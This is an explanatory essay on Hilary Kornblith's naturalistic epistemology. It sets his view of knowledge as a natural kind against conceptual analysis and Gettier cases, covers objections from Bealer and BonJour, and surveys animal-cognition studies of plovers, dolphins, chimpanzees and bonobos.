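# Studying knowledge as a natural phenomenon instead of analysing the concept

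## What is the difference between studying knowledge and analysing the concept of knowledge?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people get it, and how much of it they can have. For much of the later twentieth century, philosophers in the English-speaking world studied what knowledge is mainly by analysing the concept. They proposed a definition and tested it by asking themselves whether a person in an invented story knows something. The American philosopher Hilary Kornblith (2002), in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature*, argued that they were studying the wrong thing. In his view, knowledge is a phenomenon in the world, as gold is, and epistemologists should find out what it is by examining it. He wrote on the book's first page that "the subject matter of epistemology is knowledge itself, not our concept of knowledge."

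The difference between studying knowledge and analysing the concept of knowledge may not be obvious, because anyone who has the concept can usually tell knowledge from ignorance. Whether analysing the concept is a good way to study knowledge depends on what sort of thing knowledge is.

### Analysing the concept

The knowledge at issue is knowledge that something is so, such as Susan's knowing that Alyssa is a musician, as opposed to Susan's knowing Alyssa. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes analysing it as completing the sentence "S knows that p if and only if ...", where S is a person and p a statement, with conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. The definition has to hold in every possible case, not just every actual one, so one coherent story about a person who meets the conditions without knowing, or knows without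 meeting them, is enough to refute it. The evidence is intuitions, which are immediate judgements about whether a described case is an instance of knowledge, so no laboratory is needed.

The best-known definition of knowledge is justified true belief. S knows that p if p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p. Truth is required because nobody can know what is false, however confident they feel. Belief is required because a person who doesn't believe something hardly seems to know it. Justification is required to rule out lucky guesses. If someone flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails, they don't know that it will, even if it does.

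Hetherington (2018), in *Knowing What Knowing Is*, gives roughly this example and credits it to a book that Bertrand Russell published in 1948. A person walks past a wall clock, sees that it reads 9:12, and believes that it is 9:12. The belief is true, but the clock stopped at 9:12 the day before. The belief also seems justified, because looking at a clock is one of the best ways to tell the time. Yet most philosophers judge that this person does not know what time it is.

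Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, used the example only to show that some true beliefs are not knowledge. But the true belief in his example also has good grounds, so the example also counts against defining knowledge as justified true belief. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, made this objection explicit with two cases of his own. His argument assumes, as nearly everyone grants, that a person can be justified in believing a falsehood. If a justified belief can be false, it can also be true only by luck. Philosophers now use the name "Gettier case" for any justified true belief that most people judge not to be knowledge because it is true by luck.

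Philosophers proposed a long series of repairs. One was to require that the belief not rest on anything false, since the passer-by wrongly presupposes that the clock is working. But as the University of Edinburgh (2024) explains, it is hard to define "presupposition" in a way that excludes the clock case without also excluding ordinary knowledge, because many things that people seem to know involve some false presupposition. In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed that a knower would not have believed the thing if it had been false. This excludes the clock case, because the passer-by would still have believed that it was 9:12 if it had been 9:20. But it also implies that a man can know that he has hands without knowing that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon, because a victim of the demon would believe that he wasn't one. Most epistemologists could not accept that combination. In 1994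 Linda Zagzebski argued that this kind of repair cannot succeed. For any extra condition that does not itself guarantee truth, one can describe a justified belief that meets the condition but is false, then change the story so that the belief is true by accident. No analysis has won wide acceptance, and some philosophers have concluded that knowledge cannot be analysed at all.

Philosophers who analyse knowledge do not all agree that they are analysing a concept, which makes the contrast in this section's title less clear. Some think they are finding out what knowledge itself consists of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to a chemist who breaks down a sample to learn its composition. Many leave the matter open, since a good analysis has to get the possible cases right on either reading. But whatever they take their subject to be, they rely mostly on judgements about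 imagined people, whereas a chemist examines an actual sample. Kornblith therefore objects to their evidence as much as to their stated subject.

### What is gold?

Gold is the chemical element whose atoms have 79 protons. Nobody could have learned this by thinking about the word "gold", or by asking competent speakers which imaginary lumps they would call gold. People used words for gold for thousands of years, and identified it fairly well by its colour, weight and softness, before anyone had the idea of a proton. Asking them about imaginary lumps would have revealed only what they believed about gold.

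If ancient goldsmiths had no idea what gold is, how could their word refer to that element? The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed a causal (or historical) theory of reference for words like "gold", in place of the natural view that a word stands for whatever fits the description its users have in mind. In outline, people come across some samples and introduce a word for that kind of stuff, whatever it may turn out to be, and later speakers pick the word up from earlier ones. This connection with a real kind in the world settles what the word refers to, even if the users' description is thin or wrong.

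Kornblith draws two conclusions from their work. First, a word can refer to a natural kind even if some of the samples that led people to introduce it did not belong to that kind. "Gold" would still refer to gold if the original samples had included a few lumps of pyrite. Second, the word can refer to the kind even if the early users' most central beliefs about it were false. Some alchemists believed that gold was a compound of sulphur and mercury, which was a false belief about gold rather than a true belief about some other substance.

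Applying this to knowledge shows the motive for Kornblith's programme. Descartes held that knowledge requires certainty, and hardly any epistemologist now agrees. If "knowledge" works as "gold" does, Descartes had a false belief about the same thing that present-day epistemologists are trying to understand, and their beliefs about it could be false too. Frank Jackson, a leading defender of conceptual analysis, disagrees. He holds that intuitions about possible cases reveal which features are central to a subject, and that someone who gives up those features has changed the subject. Kornblith answers that the word's link to the real kind keeps the subject the same, so people can give up even central beliefs about it.

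That answer depends on the causal theory of reference. Kornblith says that he takes this theory for granted and that its details remain to be worked out. He argues for the further claim that reference to knowledge may work in the same way as reference to gold. Someone could accept everything Kripke and Putnam held about gold and still doubt this claim.

### Natural kinds

The doubt is whether knowledge is a natural kind, a category whose members share an underlying unity that supports explanation and prediction. Gold is a natural kind because its atomic structure explains why samples are yellow and soft and don't tarnish, and what a chemist learns from one pure sample applies to the next. Weeds have no such unity, since a weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it, and a botanist has nothing to discover about what dandelions and bindweed have in common as weeds. For a category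 like that, an account of how people apply the word may be the only account possible.

Speakers cannot always tell in advance whether the things they call by one name share an underlying nature. Jade turned out to be two different minerals that look alike. Kornblith points out that people had to discover empirically that the samples they called gold shared some deep property responsible for the surface features they first noticed, and that the samples might not have shared one. He accepts the same risk for knowledge. If the things people call knowledge had no more in common than ships, shoes and sealing wax, the right conclusion would be that there is no such thing as knowledge, though he doesn't think this at all likely.

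Gold is a misleading model in one respect, because all gold shares a single exact property that nothing else has. Members of a biological species resemble one another more loosely. Wolves typically have four legs, a thick coat and a particular set of teeth, and they hunt in packs, but a three-legged wolf that lives alone is still a wolf. Some animals, such as the offspring of wolves and dogs, are hard to classify. Still, the features occur together far too regularly for coincidence, because wolves descend from common ancestors and breed with one another, and because selection works against pups that depart too far from the pattern. A zoologist who has seen only a wolf's skull can therefore predict a good deal about the rest of the animal.

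The philosopher Richard Boyd built an account of natural kinds around this sort of case. He defines a kind as a homeostatic property cluster, a group of properties that occur together because something keeps them together. ("Homeostasis" is the physiological term for how a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady.) According to a review of Kornblith's *A Naturalistic Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kornblith adopts Boyd's account, on which the clustered properties support and reinforce one another when outside conditions change. This makes the claim that knowledge is a natural kind easier to believe than the comparison with gold alone would, because knowledge then needs only a set of features that regularly occur together and something in the world that explains why they do, rather than anything like an atomic number. The same review questions whether every notion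 that interests philosophers has a kind of this sort behind it. If "explanation", for example, doesn't, it is unclear what someone following Kornblith's method should do with it.

Kornblith arrives at a form of reliabilism, the view that knowledge is, roughly, true belief that comes from a process that tends to yield true beliefs. Good eyesight in daylight is such a process, unlike wishful thinking. The believer doesn't have to be able to give reasons, or even to have thought about whether the process is a good one, so a dog can have knowledge. (Whether reliability rules out lucky cases, such as reading the correct time from a stopped clock, is disputed.) Kornblith describes his 2002 account as very similar to the reliabilism Alvin Goldman had defended since the 1970s. His method is what's new. He draws on scientific work on animal behaviour and gives intuitions about imagined cases only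 a limited place, mostly at the start of an inquiry.

### Quine and Goldman

Kornblith belongs to a wider movement, naturalistic epistemology, whose members treat the study of knowledge as part of empirical science or at least continuous with it. They disagree about how much of traditional epistemology to keep.

W. V. Quine would have kept little of traditional epistemology. His essay "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969) gave the movement its name, according to Brown and Luper (2010) in *Naturalized epistemology*. Descartes had hoped to rest science on foundations that nobody could doubt, and the logical empiricists of the early twentieth century hoped at least to rebuild it, step by explicit step, from statements about sense experience. Quine argued that neither project could work, because talk about physical bodies does not translate into talk about sensations, and because the inference from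 sensory evidence to scientific theory always falls short of certainty. He proposed that we instead study how people in fact get from the stimulation of their sense organs to a theory of the world. Epistemology then "falls into place as a chapter of psychology and hence of natural science." Kornblith, in *What Is Naturalistic Epistemology?*, gives this a strong reading, on which psychology replaces epistemology much as chemistry replaced alchemy.

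Jaegwon Kim made the standard objection to Quine's approach in 1988. Psychologists describe how people form beliefs, while epistemologists want to know which beliefs people are justified in forming, and Kim argued that a subject without that question is not epistemology. Quine's answer, in later writings that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* quotes at length, was that the normative part of epistemology is a branch of engineering, concerned with what works for getting at the truth, or at least for prediction. On this view, people should distrust soothsayers because soothsaying doesn't work for either purpose.

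Kornblith agrees with Quine that the work is entirely empirical. But Quine thought the notion of knowledge was so imprecise that theorists should give it up, while Kornblith thinks knowledge is something we can have a theory of. He also denies that psychologists will replace epistemologists, because questions about knowledge and evidence remain good questions and philosophers have a special interest in them. He compares epistemologists to biologists, who still have their own subject even though they admit that chemistry bears on it.

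Goldman is closer to tradition than Kornblith. His position, which he calls moderate naturalism, is that whether a belief is justified depends on the psychological processes that produce or preserve it, and that epistemologists need help from the sciences, above all the science of the mind. Philosophers first analyse the ordinary concepts of knowledge and justification from the armchair. Goldman thinks this analysis shows that reliability is central to both. Psychologists then help establish which of the processes available to humans are reliable. In his later work, Goldman treated even the armchair analysis as a sort of experiment, in which a philosopher considers a case and observes how she applies her own concept to it.

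By then Goldman and Kornblith agreed about a great deal, including reliabilism and the empirical character of philosophical method, but they still disagreed about what the armchair stage is for. Goldman held that epistemologists have to describe the ordinary notions first, or they won't know what needs correcting. Kornblith replied that nobody thinks chemists must begin by setting out folk ideas about chemistry, especially if doing so would take the whole profession a few thousand years. If knowledge is a natural kind, he argued, epistemologists can skip that step too. Goldman doubted that knowledge is a natural kind. If he is right, the comparison with chemistry fails, and the ordinary concept may be the only thing that groups cases of knowledge together.

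## How does Kornblith propose to investigate knowledge without analysing the concept?

Kornblith models epistemology on the work of a rock collector who has noticed an interesting kind of stone and wants to find out what its samples have in common. She starts by gathering obvious samples. She can't yet say what makes them a single kind, and she doesn't need to, because, as with gold, her subject is whatever kind most of the samples belong to.

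An epistemologist would also start with obvious cases of knowledge, such as that of a woman who looks out of a window in good light and sees that it is raining. The epistemologist would then look for what these cases share, as the collector does when she scratches her stones, weighs them and looks at their crystals under a microscope. If she finds a structure that explains why they are all green and hard, she has found what makes them a kind. What she learns can also correct her first sorting. A stone that she took for a perfect sample may turn out to be a different mineral, and a dull lump that she nearly threw away may belong to the kind. *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* (2007), a handout from a Harvard philosophy seminar, sets out the method in five steps, and in the fifth the collector decides that some of her original samples were mistakes. Epistemologists should likewise be ready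 to learn that some apparently obvious cases of knowledge weren't knowledge.

Epistemologists may find that the things people call knowledge have no deeper unity, as with jade, and they would then have to make that plain. Kornblith also considers the possibility that only a social role unites these things, as on the view that knowledge is merely a vehicle of power. He grants that knowledge may play such a role but expects some deeper fact about it to explain why it can.

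### The use of intuitions

Kornblith explains how epistemologists could learn about knowledge by consulting their intuitions about stories, even if knowledge is out in the world. He thinks they are doing the same thing as someone who answers a question about rocks by asking herself what she believes about rocks. This is reasonable if her beliefs are accurate or she has no better source.

This makes an intuition an ordinary empirical judgement. A novice collector may already sort stones by hardness and ignore their size. Her background beliefs guide her without her noticing, and other novices agree with her because they share those beliefs. Kornblith thinks that philosophers agree about Gettier cases for the same reason, so he doesn't take their agreement as a sign of insight that bypasses experience. He still gives agreement some weight. If a philosopher finds that nobody shares the intuitions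 on which her account of knowledge rests, she should suspect that she has made a mistake or is no longer studying what the others are studying.

Intuitions matter most at the beginning of an inquiry, which could never start if people's untutored judgements had no connection with its subject. Once a good theory exists, an earlier intuition counts for little unless the theory supports it. Kornblith disagrees with philosophers who dismiss an intuition because a theory produced it and look for judgements free of theory, since even a beginner's judgements depend on background theory. If a bad theory has distorted people's judgements, he thinks they need a better theory. A geologist's quick verdict on a stone is worth more than a beginner's because the geologist knows more geology.

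Kornblith sees this change in the recent history of his own subject. Naturalists once wrote papers much like everybody else's, full of examples and counterexamples, and he thinks they were right to, because nobody had a worked-out theory. Later they turned to psychologists' work on inference and on how people form concepts, and to studies of how scientists divide up their labour. (Surveying the public's intuitions is not what he has in mind. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he said that experimental philosophers who study folk concepts make the same mistake as armchair philosophers.)

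Even then, naturalists still use intuitions about questions that no theory yet covers. For example, some bacteria contain tiny magnetic particles, called magnetosomes, that align the bacteria with the earth's magnetic field and so help steer them away from oxygen. Philosophers of mind who know the biology still rely on intuition when they ask whether the particles represent the direction of the field or the absence of oxygen.

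### Imagined cases

Kornblith complains that testing a theory against imagined cases is both too narrow and too broad. It is too narrow because inquiry turns up possibilities that nobody would have imagined. For example, someone sorting imaginary minerals would never have guessed that diamond and the graphite in a pencil are made of the same element.

Kornblith thinks a philosophical theory has to cover only the cases that the laws of nature allow, not every case people can imagine, because people can imagine things that can't exist. The same rule applies to classifying stones. A collector can imagine a stone whose colour, hardness and malleability fit nowhere in the standard classification, but if the laws of nature rule out that combination, the stone is no objection to the classification.

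The rule would help reliabilists. In a well-known example from the philosopher Laurence BonJour, a man named Norman is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against his having this power. Many philosophers judge that his clairvoyant beliefs aren't knowledge, even though they are reliably produced. If the laws of nature rule out clairvoyance, a reliabilist can ignore Norman. But a critic can replace clairvoyance with some strange but possible sense organ, and the rule doesn't help with the stopped clock, because clocks do stop. Philosophers who think they are defining a concept will also reject the rule, since they want a definition to hold in every possible case. Kornblith can insist on the rule only if he is right that knowledge is more like a mineral than a concept.

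Kornblith also argues that intuitions about knowledge can be out of date. Descartes wanted results in the sciences that were "firm and lasting", and he thought only an absolute guarantee could make them so. Scientists later got lasting results without one. Their predictions improved, their explanations covered more, and engineers built things that wouldn't work unless the theories were roughly true. Kornblith thinks this record, rather than any direct insight into the nature of knowledge, is why almost everyone now finds it obvious that knowledge doesn't require certainty. Consulting intuitions would be as good as examining the facts if intuitions kept up with the evidence, but a society takes a long time to absorb a discovery, so its intuitions at any given time are likely to lag behind what is known.

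Kornblith tells this history in a paragraph and doesn't document it. Philosophers may instead have dropped the certainty requirement because they couldn't believe its implication that people know almost nothing. In that case, they favoured one set of intuitions over another. Either way, what seems obvious about knowledge has changed and may change again.

### Does naturalism defeat itself?

The philosopher George Bealer thinks naturalists can't consistently work this way. In *The Incoherence of Empiricism* (1992), a symposium with Strawson, Bealer attacks Quine's version of empiricism, especially its principle that a person's evidence consists only of experiences and observations. Kornblith accepts the label "empiricist", so he takes the attack to be aimed at him too.

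Bealer starts from a Gettier case. A driver passes thousands of white poodles that look exactly like sheep from the road. He believes there is a sheep in the pasture, and he is right, because one real sheep is hidden among the poodles. Yet he doesn't seem to know that there is a sheep there. Philosophers of all schools use verdicts like this one as evidence, even though they aren't observations.

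When a person has an intuition in Bealer's sense, it seems to her, as a purely intellectual matter, that something is so and could not be otherwise. It can still seem so even if she doesn't believe it, just as one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion still looks longer after she has measured both and found them equal. Bealer calls such intuitions a priori, the philosophical term for what people can know or justifiably believe independently of experience.

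Bealer then offers empiricists a dilemma. They rely on intuition to decide what counts as an observation, a theory or a simple explanation. Bealer grants that a theory can correct ordinary errors. A man with astigmatism, for example, can learn from his other observations that he misjudges shapes. But if people's intuitions about what counts as an observation or an explanation are unreliable, Bealer argues, their errors will spread through the whole theory and they will have no way to find them. If these intuitions are reliable, then so is people's intuition that intuitions are evidence, and empiricism is false.

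*Bursting Bealer's Bubble* (2020) objects that this argument begs the question against Quine by assuming foundationalism, the view that some beliefs are justified without support from others and justify the rest. Kornblith replies more simply that intuitions are evidence but are not a priori. On this view, a naturalist who judges that the driver doesn't know is relying on past experience, like a collector who can tell at a glance that a stone doesn't belong.

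In *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori*, Albert Casullo argues that neither Bealer nor Kornblith has settled whether intuitions are a priori. Bealer identifies a priori intuitions by how they seem to the person who has them, but a judgement's seeming necessary can't reveal whether experience helped to produce it. Kornblith argues from the fact that people can correct their intuitions and that background beliefs shape them. The possibility of correction does little to show that intuitions aren't a priori. The logician Gottlob Frege gave up an axiom about sets after Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it, but his original justification may still have been a priori. The influence of background beliefs would support Kornblith if those beliefs came from experience, but Casullo points out that showing this requires empirical evidence, which Kornblith doesn't supply. The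 omission is awkward for a naturalist, though psychologists could provide the evidence.

Bealer also argues that excluding intuition is as arbitrary as accepting the evidence of sight while ignoring touch and hearing. People have good grounds for ignoring tea leaves, because the readings don't agree with one another and neither other readers nor events confirm them. Intuitions about particular cases mostly pass these tests.

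Much of this argument doesn't apply to Kornblith, because he doesn't exclude intuitions. But he does let theory override them, and Bealer would object to that too. Bealer holds that intuition is as basic a source of evidence as the senses, and that a theory drawn from some basic sources can't be used to discredit another basic source. He calls intuition basic on the ground that, intuitively, it is. Casullo notes that a political leader's followers could defend his pronouncements in the same way if they had the intuition that his word was as basic a source of evidence as sight.

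### Judging rules of inference by their results

Bealer adds that people rely on intuition when they follow rules of inference, and BonJour makes a similar point about reasoning in general. Casullo (2000), in *The Coherence of Empiricism*, reconstructs BonJour's argument. Experience directly justifies only beliefs about particular things at particular places and times. Going beyond those beliefs requires inferences, which require general principles, and no experience of particular things can justify a general principle. BonJour therefore calls rejecting a priori justification "intellectual suicide", because people who reject it can't justify any inference beyond what they directly experience.

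Kornblith holds that an inference is legitimate if it belongs to a type that tends to produce true beliefs in the environments where people live. Whether it meets a priori standards doesn't matter, because a rule may work well without meeting them, and some rules that meet them may require more computation than anyone can manage. People can get justified beliefs by using a reliable rule without recognising that it is reliable. Psychologists can study how people reason, and people can then try to change the habits that turn out to be unreliable.

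But to test whether a habit of inference is reliable, the psychologists must themselves generalise from samples and choose the hypothesis that best explains their data. The reliability of these practices is also in question, so judging rules by their reliability presupposes some of the rules.

This circle doesn't make the exercise empty, because a rule can fail the test. Kornblith told Marshall that experimental psychologists have shown some human mechanisms for forming beliefs to be quite unreliable. They found this out by ordinary scientific reasoning, which can't detect an error that affects all their reasoning at once. Kornblith says his real ground for confidence is the success of science, with its increasingly accurate predictions. But concluding from this success that scientists' methods are reliable is itself an inference to the best explanation.

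BonJour raised a related objection in a later exchange. Kornblith (2006), in *Reply to Bermudez and BonJour*, quotes him as saying that if neither an investigator nor her audience has any access to whether her inferences are reliable, none of them can tell good reasons from bad ones. Kornblith replies that people can tell whether something is true if they respond appropriately to situations in which it is true. A person who believes something when and only when it is true is not in a bad position, even if she can't establish by reflection that her way of forming the belief is reliable.

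He also argues that BonJour's standard is too high for BonJour himself to meet. BonJour admits that nobody can give the kind of reason he demands for trusting memory, so any belief that depends on memory also lacks one. Casullo finds the same difficulty in BonJour's demand that empiricists show their standards lead to truth. If someone asks why a belief based on a priori insight is likely to be true, a rationalist can appeal to further a priori insight, which is circular, or to experience, which undercuts the claim that the justification is a priori. BonJour replies that a priori insight is a good reason in its own right, but Casullo points out that empiricists can say the same about their own standards.

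The circle is therefore no reason to prefer BonJour's position to Kornblith's, but it does limit what Kornblith can claim. On his view, if people's ways of reasoning are in fact reliable, people can have knowledge, including knowledge that their reasoning is reliable. But he can't offer a doubter a way to check that reliability without using the reasoning in doubt.

### The word "justified"

Bealer's remaining objection is that Quine's principle fails its own standard. As Bealer presents it, the principle says that people are justified in accepting only what belongs to the simplest complete formulation of the natural sciences. But that formulation wouldn't contain the word "justified" or any means of defining it, so it wouldn't include the principle, and nobody would be justified in accepting the principle. Casullo sets this argument aside because it applies only to a narrow version of empiricism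 that most present-day empiricists reject.

Kornblith replies that to be respectable, a word has to belong to some successful empirical theory, but that theory doesn't have to be physics. The words biologists use, for example, don't need to appear in physics. In the first chapter of his book, he has yet to show that any science needs the word "knowledge". He would also need to show that "simplest" and "explain", which are on Bealer's list too, have a place in some empirical theory.

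### Studying natural kinds from the armchair

Kornblith's method relies on the idea of a natural kind, and it isn't clear that anyone arrived at that idea by his method. *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* raises this worry about Boyd's account, on which a kind is a cluster of properties that maintain and reinforce one another. If this means only that the properties tend to occur together when conditions change, far too many things will count as natural kinds. If it means that the properties must help to hold the cluster together, quarks don't seem to count, although they look like as good an example as any. Philosophers argue about definitions of knowledge in the same way, by proposing a condition and then thinking of a counterexample.

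Kornblith could answer that the judgement about quarks is empirical, and that physicists have justified it by their success in explanation and prediction. He told Marshall that he believes in natural kinds because he needs something like them to make sense of laws of nature and successful induction. This reasoning makes the general idea of natural kinds a commitment of science, but it doesn't establish which definition of a natural kind is right.

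The theory of reference he borrows from Kripke and Putnam is a harder case. In the 2002 book, Kornblith lists the literature on that theory among his examples of philosophy driven by intuitions. One of its best-known thought experiments is Putnam's Twin Earth, where a liquid looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. The laws of nature probably rule out such a liquid, so by Kornblith's rule a theory doesn't have to account for it. He could base the theory of reference on actual history instead, such as the alchemists' false beliefs about gold. He would still have to judge that the alchemists were talking about gold. He would also have to treat that judgement as he treats the collector's first samples, and accept that a better theory of language might overturn it.

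## What have studies of animals found about what animals know?

Kornblith takes his samples of knowledge from cognitive ethology, the study of animals' mental capacities, especially in their natural surroundings. The zoologist Donald Griffin started the field in the 1970s, when scientists mostly avoided the subject, with books arguing that animals think and are conscious.

Some experiments test whether an animal knows something, such as where its nest is. Others test whether it represents what another animal knows, such as whether a rival has seen some food. These two questions are easy to confuse, but an animal could know a great deal without any concept of knowledge, just as it can digest food without any concept of digestion. Kornblith's theory depends on the answer to the first question, but many of the best-known experiments address the second.

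### Plovers that feign injury

Piping plovers are small shorebirds that nest on open sand, where a fox or a person can walk up to the eggs. When an intruder comes near, a parent may leave the nest and act as if it had a broken wing. Stanford University's *Distraction Displays* describes such birds spreading and dragging a wing or tail while fluttering slowly away from the nest. A predator that follows what looks like an easy meal ends up some distance from the eggs, and the bird then flies off.

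Some naturalists thought the display was a kind of fit, caused by conflicting impulses to flee and to stay. Carolyn Ristau, an ethologist who worked closely with Griffin, suggested instead that the bird wants to lead the intruder away and does what it needs to, within limits, to achieve that. If she was right, the bird should display in a direction that would lead the intruder away from the young, watch the intruder, and change its behaviour if the intruder doesn't follow.

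Ristau tested this by having people walk towards the eggs or young of piping plovers and Wilson's plovers. The birds usually displayed in places where a person following them would move away from the nest. They looked back at the person as they went, and if the person stopped following, the birds often came closer and tried again.

In another experiment, one person behaved threateningly near the nest and another walked past at a distance and ignored it. When both later walked by in the same way, the plovers reacted more strongly to the one who had been threatening. Ristau also had people walk past a nest while looking either towards it or out to sea, and the birds were more disturbed when the walker looked towards the nest. In *Pathological complexity and the function of consciousness in nature*, Veit (2025) cites her experiments as evidence that plovers use the display strategically and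 not as a reflex.

Other plovers behave similarly, though not uniformly. Ingvar Byrkjedal studied lesser golden-plovers at Churchill, Manitoba, which typically left their nests when a person came within about 100 metres. They only sometimes went on to perform a distraction display, but some birds first flew or ran to a position between the intruder and the nest, which is hard to explain if the display is just a fit.

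### Dolphins

Kornblith's other main example is a 1990 paper on dolphins and apes by Louis Herman and Palmer Morrel-Samuels. Herman's team in Hawaii had taught one bottlenose dolphin a language of gestures and another a language of computer-generated sounds. Word order mattered in both, so the same words could mean taking a hoop to a pipe or a pipe to a hoop. The dolphins carried out many new instructions, far more often than chance would predict. The dolphin taught gestures could also report whether a named object was in the pool by pressing one of two paddles.

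Training on particular sentences can't explain why the dolphins succeeded with new ones, but a sceptic can say they had learned to fill slots in a few trained patterns, using a general rule about which word names the thing to move. Following such a rule needn't amount to understanding a language. Even so, a dolphin that correctly reports that there is no ball in the pool has found out something about the pool.

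Herman and Morrel-Samuels also listed what a wild dolphin has to know: the geography of its home range, which animals there are prey and which are predators, how to catch the prey, and the ranks and friendships among members of its herd. They acknowledged that this list was partly inference. It is based on how dolphins live, and the tank experiments didn't test most of it.

### Why not call it a reflex?

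Some animal behaviour is a fixed response to a stimulus. When an egg rolls out of a greylag goose's nest, the goose reaches over it with her bill and draws it back in. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, she often finishes the movement with nothing under her bill.

A plover's response to a human intruder depends on where the nest is, where the intruder is, whether the intruder is following, and what that person did on an earlier day. The plover also uses the same information for different purposes. It uses the location of its nest to lead a fox away and, an hour later, to go back and sit on the eggs. This flexibility is the main reason for ascribing beliefs to plovers, because what an animal does about a belief depends on what else it believes and what it wants.

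Sceptics answer that this is anthropomorphism, the mistake of reading human mental life into animals. They often cite the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. For example, a plover's response to intruders does not seem to require thoughts about foxes. The bird might inherit a tendency to flutter away from its nest and to return if the intruder falls behind. It might also learn by simple conditioning to associate one person's appearance with alarm, as a dog learns to fear a vet.

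But the sceptic has to add a rule for each new finding. Once the rules include the remembered position of the nest and a particular person's past conduct, they describe a bird that stores information about the world and uses it to get what it wants. Kornblith means little more than this by "belief". The sceptic has a stronger case against richer descriptions, such as the claim that a plover intends to make the fox believe something false. Ristau hypothesised only that the bird wants the intruder to go somewhere else. Her gaze experiment is evidence that plovers detect which way a person is looking, which they could do without representing what the person sees or knows.

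The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the two temperaments in this dispute "romantic" and "killjoy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021), some philosophers think that researchers hold animals to a higher standard of evidence than humans. The entry also points out that how a scientist defines a capacity helps determine which animals turn out to have it. A researcher who counts something as knowledge only if the knower can put it into words will find none in dolphins. *Explicit knowledge in dolphins* (1999) rejects this kind of linguistic standard and recommends comparing species instead. Kornblith would agree, but the experiments alone don't settle which standard to use.

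### What chimpanzees understand about seeing

The second question became a research subject in 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. Chimpanzees seem to understand seeing, since they follow one another's gaze and beg from people by holding out a hand.

In *What Young Chimpanzees Know About Seeing* (1996), Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy tested whether young chimpanzees understand that people have to see a gesture to respond to it. A chimpanzee could beg for food from either of two people, only one of whom could see it. For example, one person might wear a blindfold over her eyes while the other wore one over her mouth, or one might have a bucket over her head while the other held a bucket beside hers. If the chimpanzees understood seeing in this way, they should have begged from the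 person who could see. At first the chimpanzees chose at random in nearly all these arrangements, though they did prefer a person facing them to one whose back was turned. With practice they did better, but further tests suggested that they had learned rules about visible features, such as choosing the person whose face was in view.

Kornblith treats this as a debunking explanation, since it explains the animals' behaviour by a simple rule instead of the understanding of other minds they had seemed to have. It shows that researchers who ascribe mental states to animals are willing to retract those claims when tests don't support them. But it debunks only an answer to the second question. The chimpanzees still learned which people were likely to feed them, which is a fact about the world that a chimpanzee can know.

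Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello thought the begging test was unnatural, since wild chimpanzees seldom have anyone offering them food. They made chimpanzees compete for it instead. In their 2000 experiments, a subordinate and a dominant animal faced each other across a room that held two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. A subordinate normally loses any contest in the open. Given a short head start, the subordinate tended to go for the hidden piece. This preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent.

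In 2001 the same researchers asked whether chimpanzees keep track of what a rival has seen earlier. The subordinate always watched a person hide the food. The dominant sometimes watched too, sometimes missed the hiding, and sometimes saw the food hidden but didn't see it later moved to a new place. Subordinates took the food more often when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed. They also took it more often when the experimenters replaced a dominant who had watched with one who hadn't, so they weren't just responding to the presence of a dominant. But in a third experiment, they didn't choose consistently between a piece of food that the dominant had seen hidden and one that it hadn't. Hare and his colleagues attributed this to the changed form of the competition.

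Another laboratory failed to reproduce the main result of 2000. Juliane Bräuer, Call and Tomasello reproduced it in 2007 and attributed the failure to differences in the layout of the enclosure. Povinelli objected more generally that a chimpanzee could succeed by following a rule about behaviour, such as avoiding food that a dominant has been facing, without understanding anything about the dominant's mind. Since chimpanzees have to judge what others see from how others look and move, they could pass almost any such experiment by following a rule of this kind.

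### Pointing for an ignorant partner

Even if subordinates were tracking minds, they may have needed to represent only what a rival knew. A chimpanzee can avoid food it thinks a rival knows about, and take other food, without thinking of the rival as ignorant. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, concluded that no controlled study had directly tested whether primates represent ignorance, and designed one.

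The researchers tested three male bonobos, Nyota (25), Kanzi (43) and Teco (13). Each sat across a table from a human partner, with three upturned cups between them, and watched a second person hide food under one cup. The bonobos had learned in earlier sessions that if the partner knew where the food was, he would reveal it and they would get it. During the hiding, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups. In 24 trials for each bonobo the barrier was solid, and in another 24 the partner watched through a window in it. The partner then looked over the cups for ten seconds and wondered aloud where the food was, even if he knew. The bonobo could point to it at any time.

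The bonobos pointed more often, and sooner, for the ignorant partner. Townrow and Krupenye estimated that the odds of pointing were about three and a half times as high as for the informed partner, with a confidence interval from about one and a half to eight. The bonobos pointed to the right cup far more often than chance, whether or not the partner had seen the hiding.

A bonobo that reliably points to the right cup has good information about where the food is. The difference in pointing bears on whether bonobos also recognise when a partner is ignorant, but it is much harder to establish that this is why they point more.

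Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, explain the difference without assuming that bonobos represent ignorance. They imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon, with the key outside the window. When a stranger passes, the prisoner bangs on the window and points to the key. She has no idea what the stranger knows, but pointing makes him more likely to pick it up. A bonobo might likewise point whenever it has no particular expectation of its partner, and not bother when it expects him to find the food. To show that bonobos represent ignorance, Royka and Santos want evidence that they expect certain behaviour from an ignorant person. For example, a bonobo might be surprised if someone who hadn't seen where the food was hidden chose the right one of fifty places on the first try.

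Townrow and Krupenye had tried to rule out the idea that bonobos point by default and stop when they detect knowledge, noting that the bonobos seldom pointed in the familiarization trials. But the partner had watched the food being hidden in those trials too, and in most of them he revealed it at once, so Royka and Santos would also expect little pointing.

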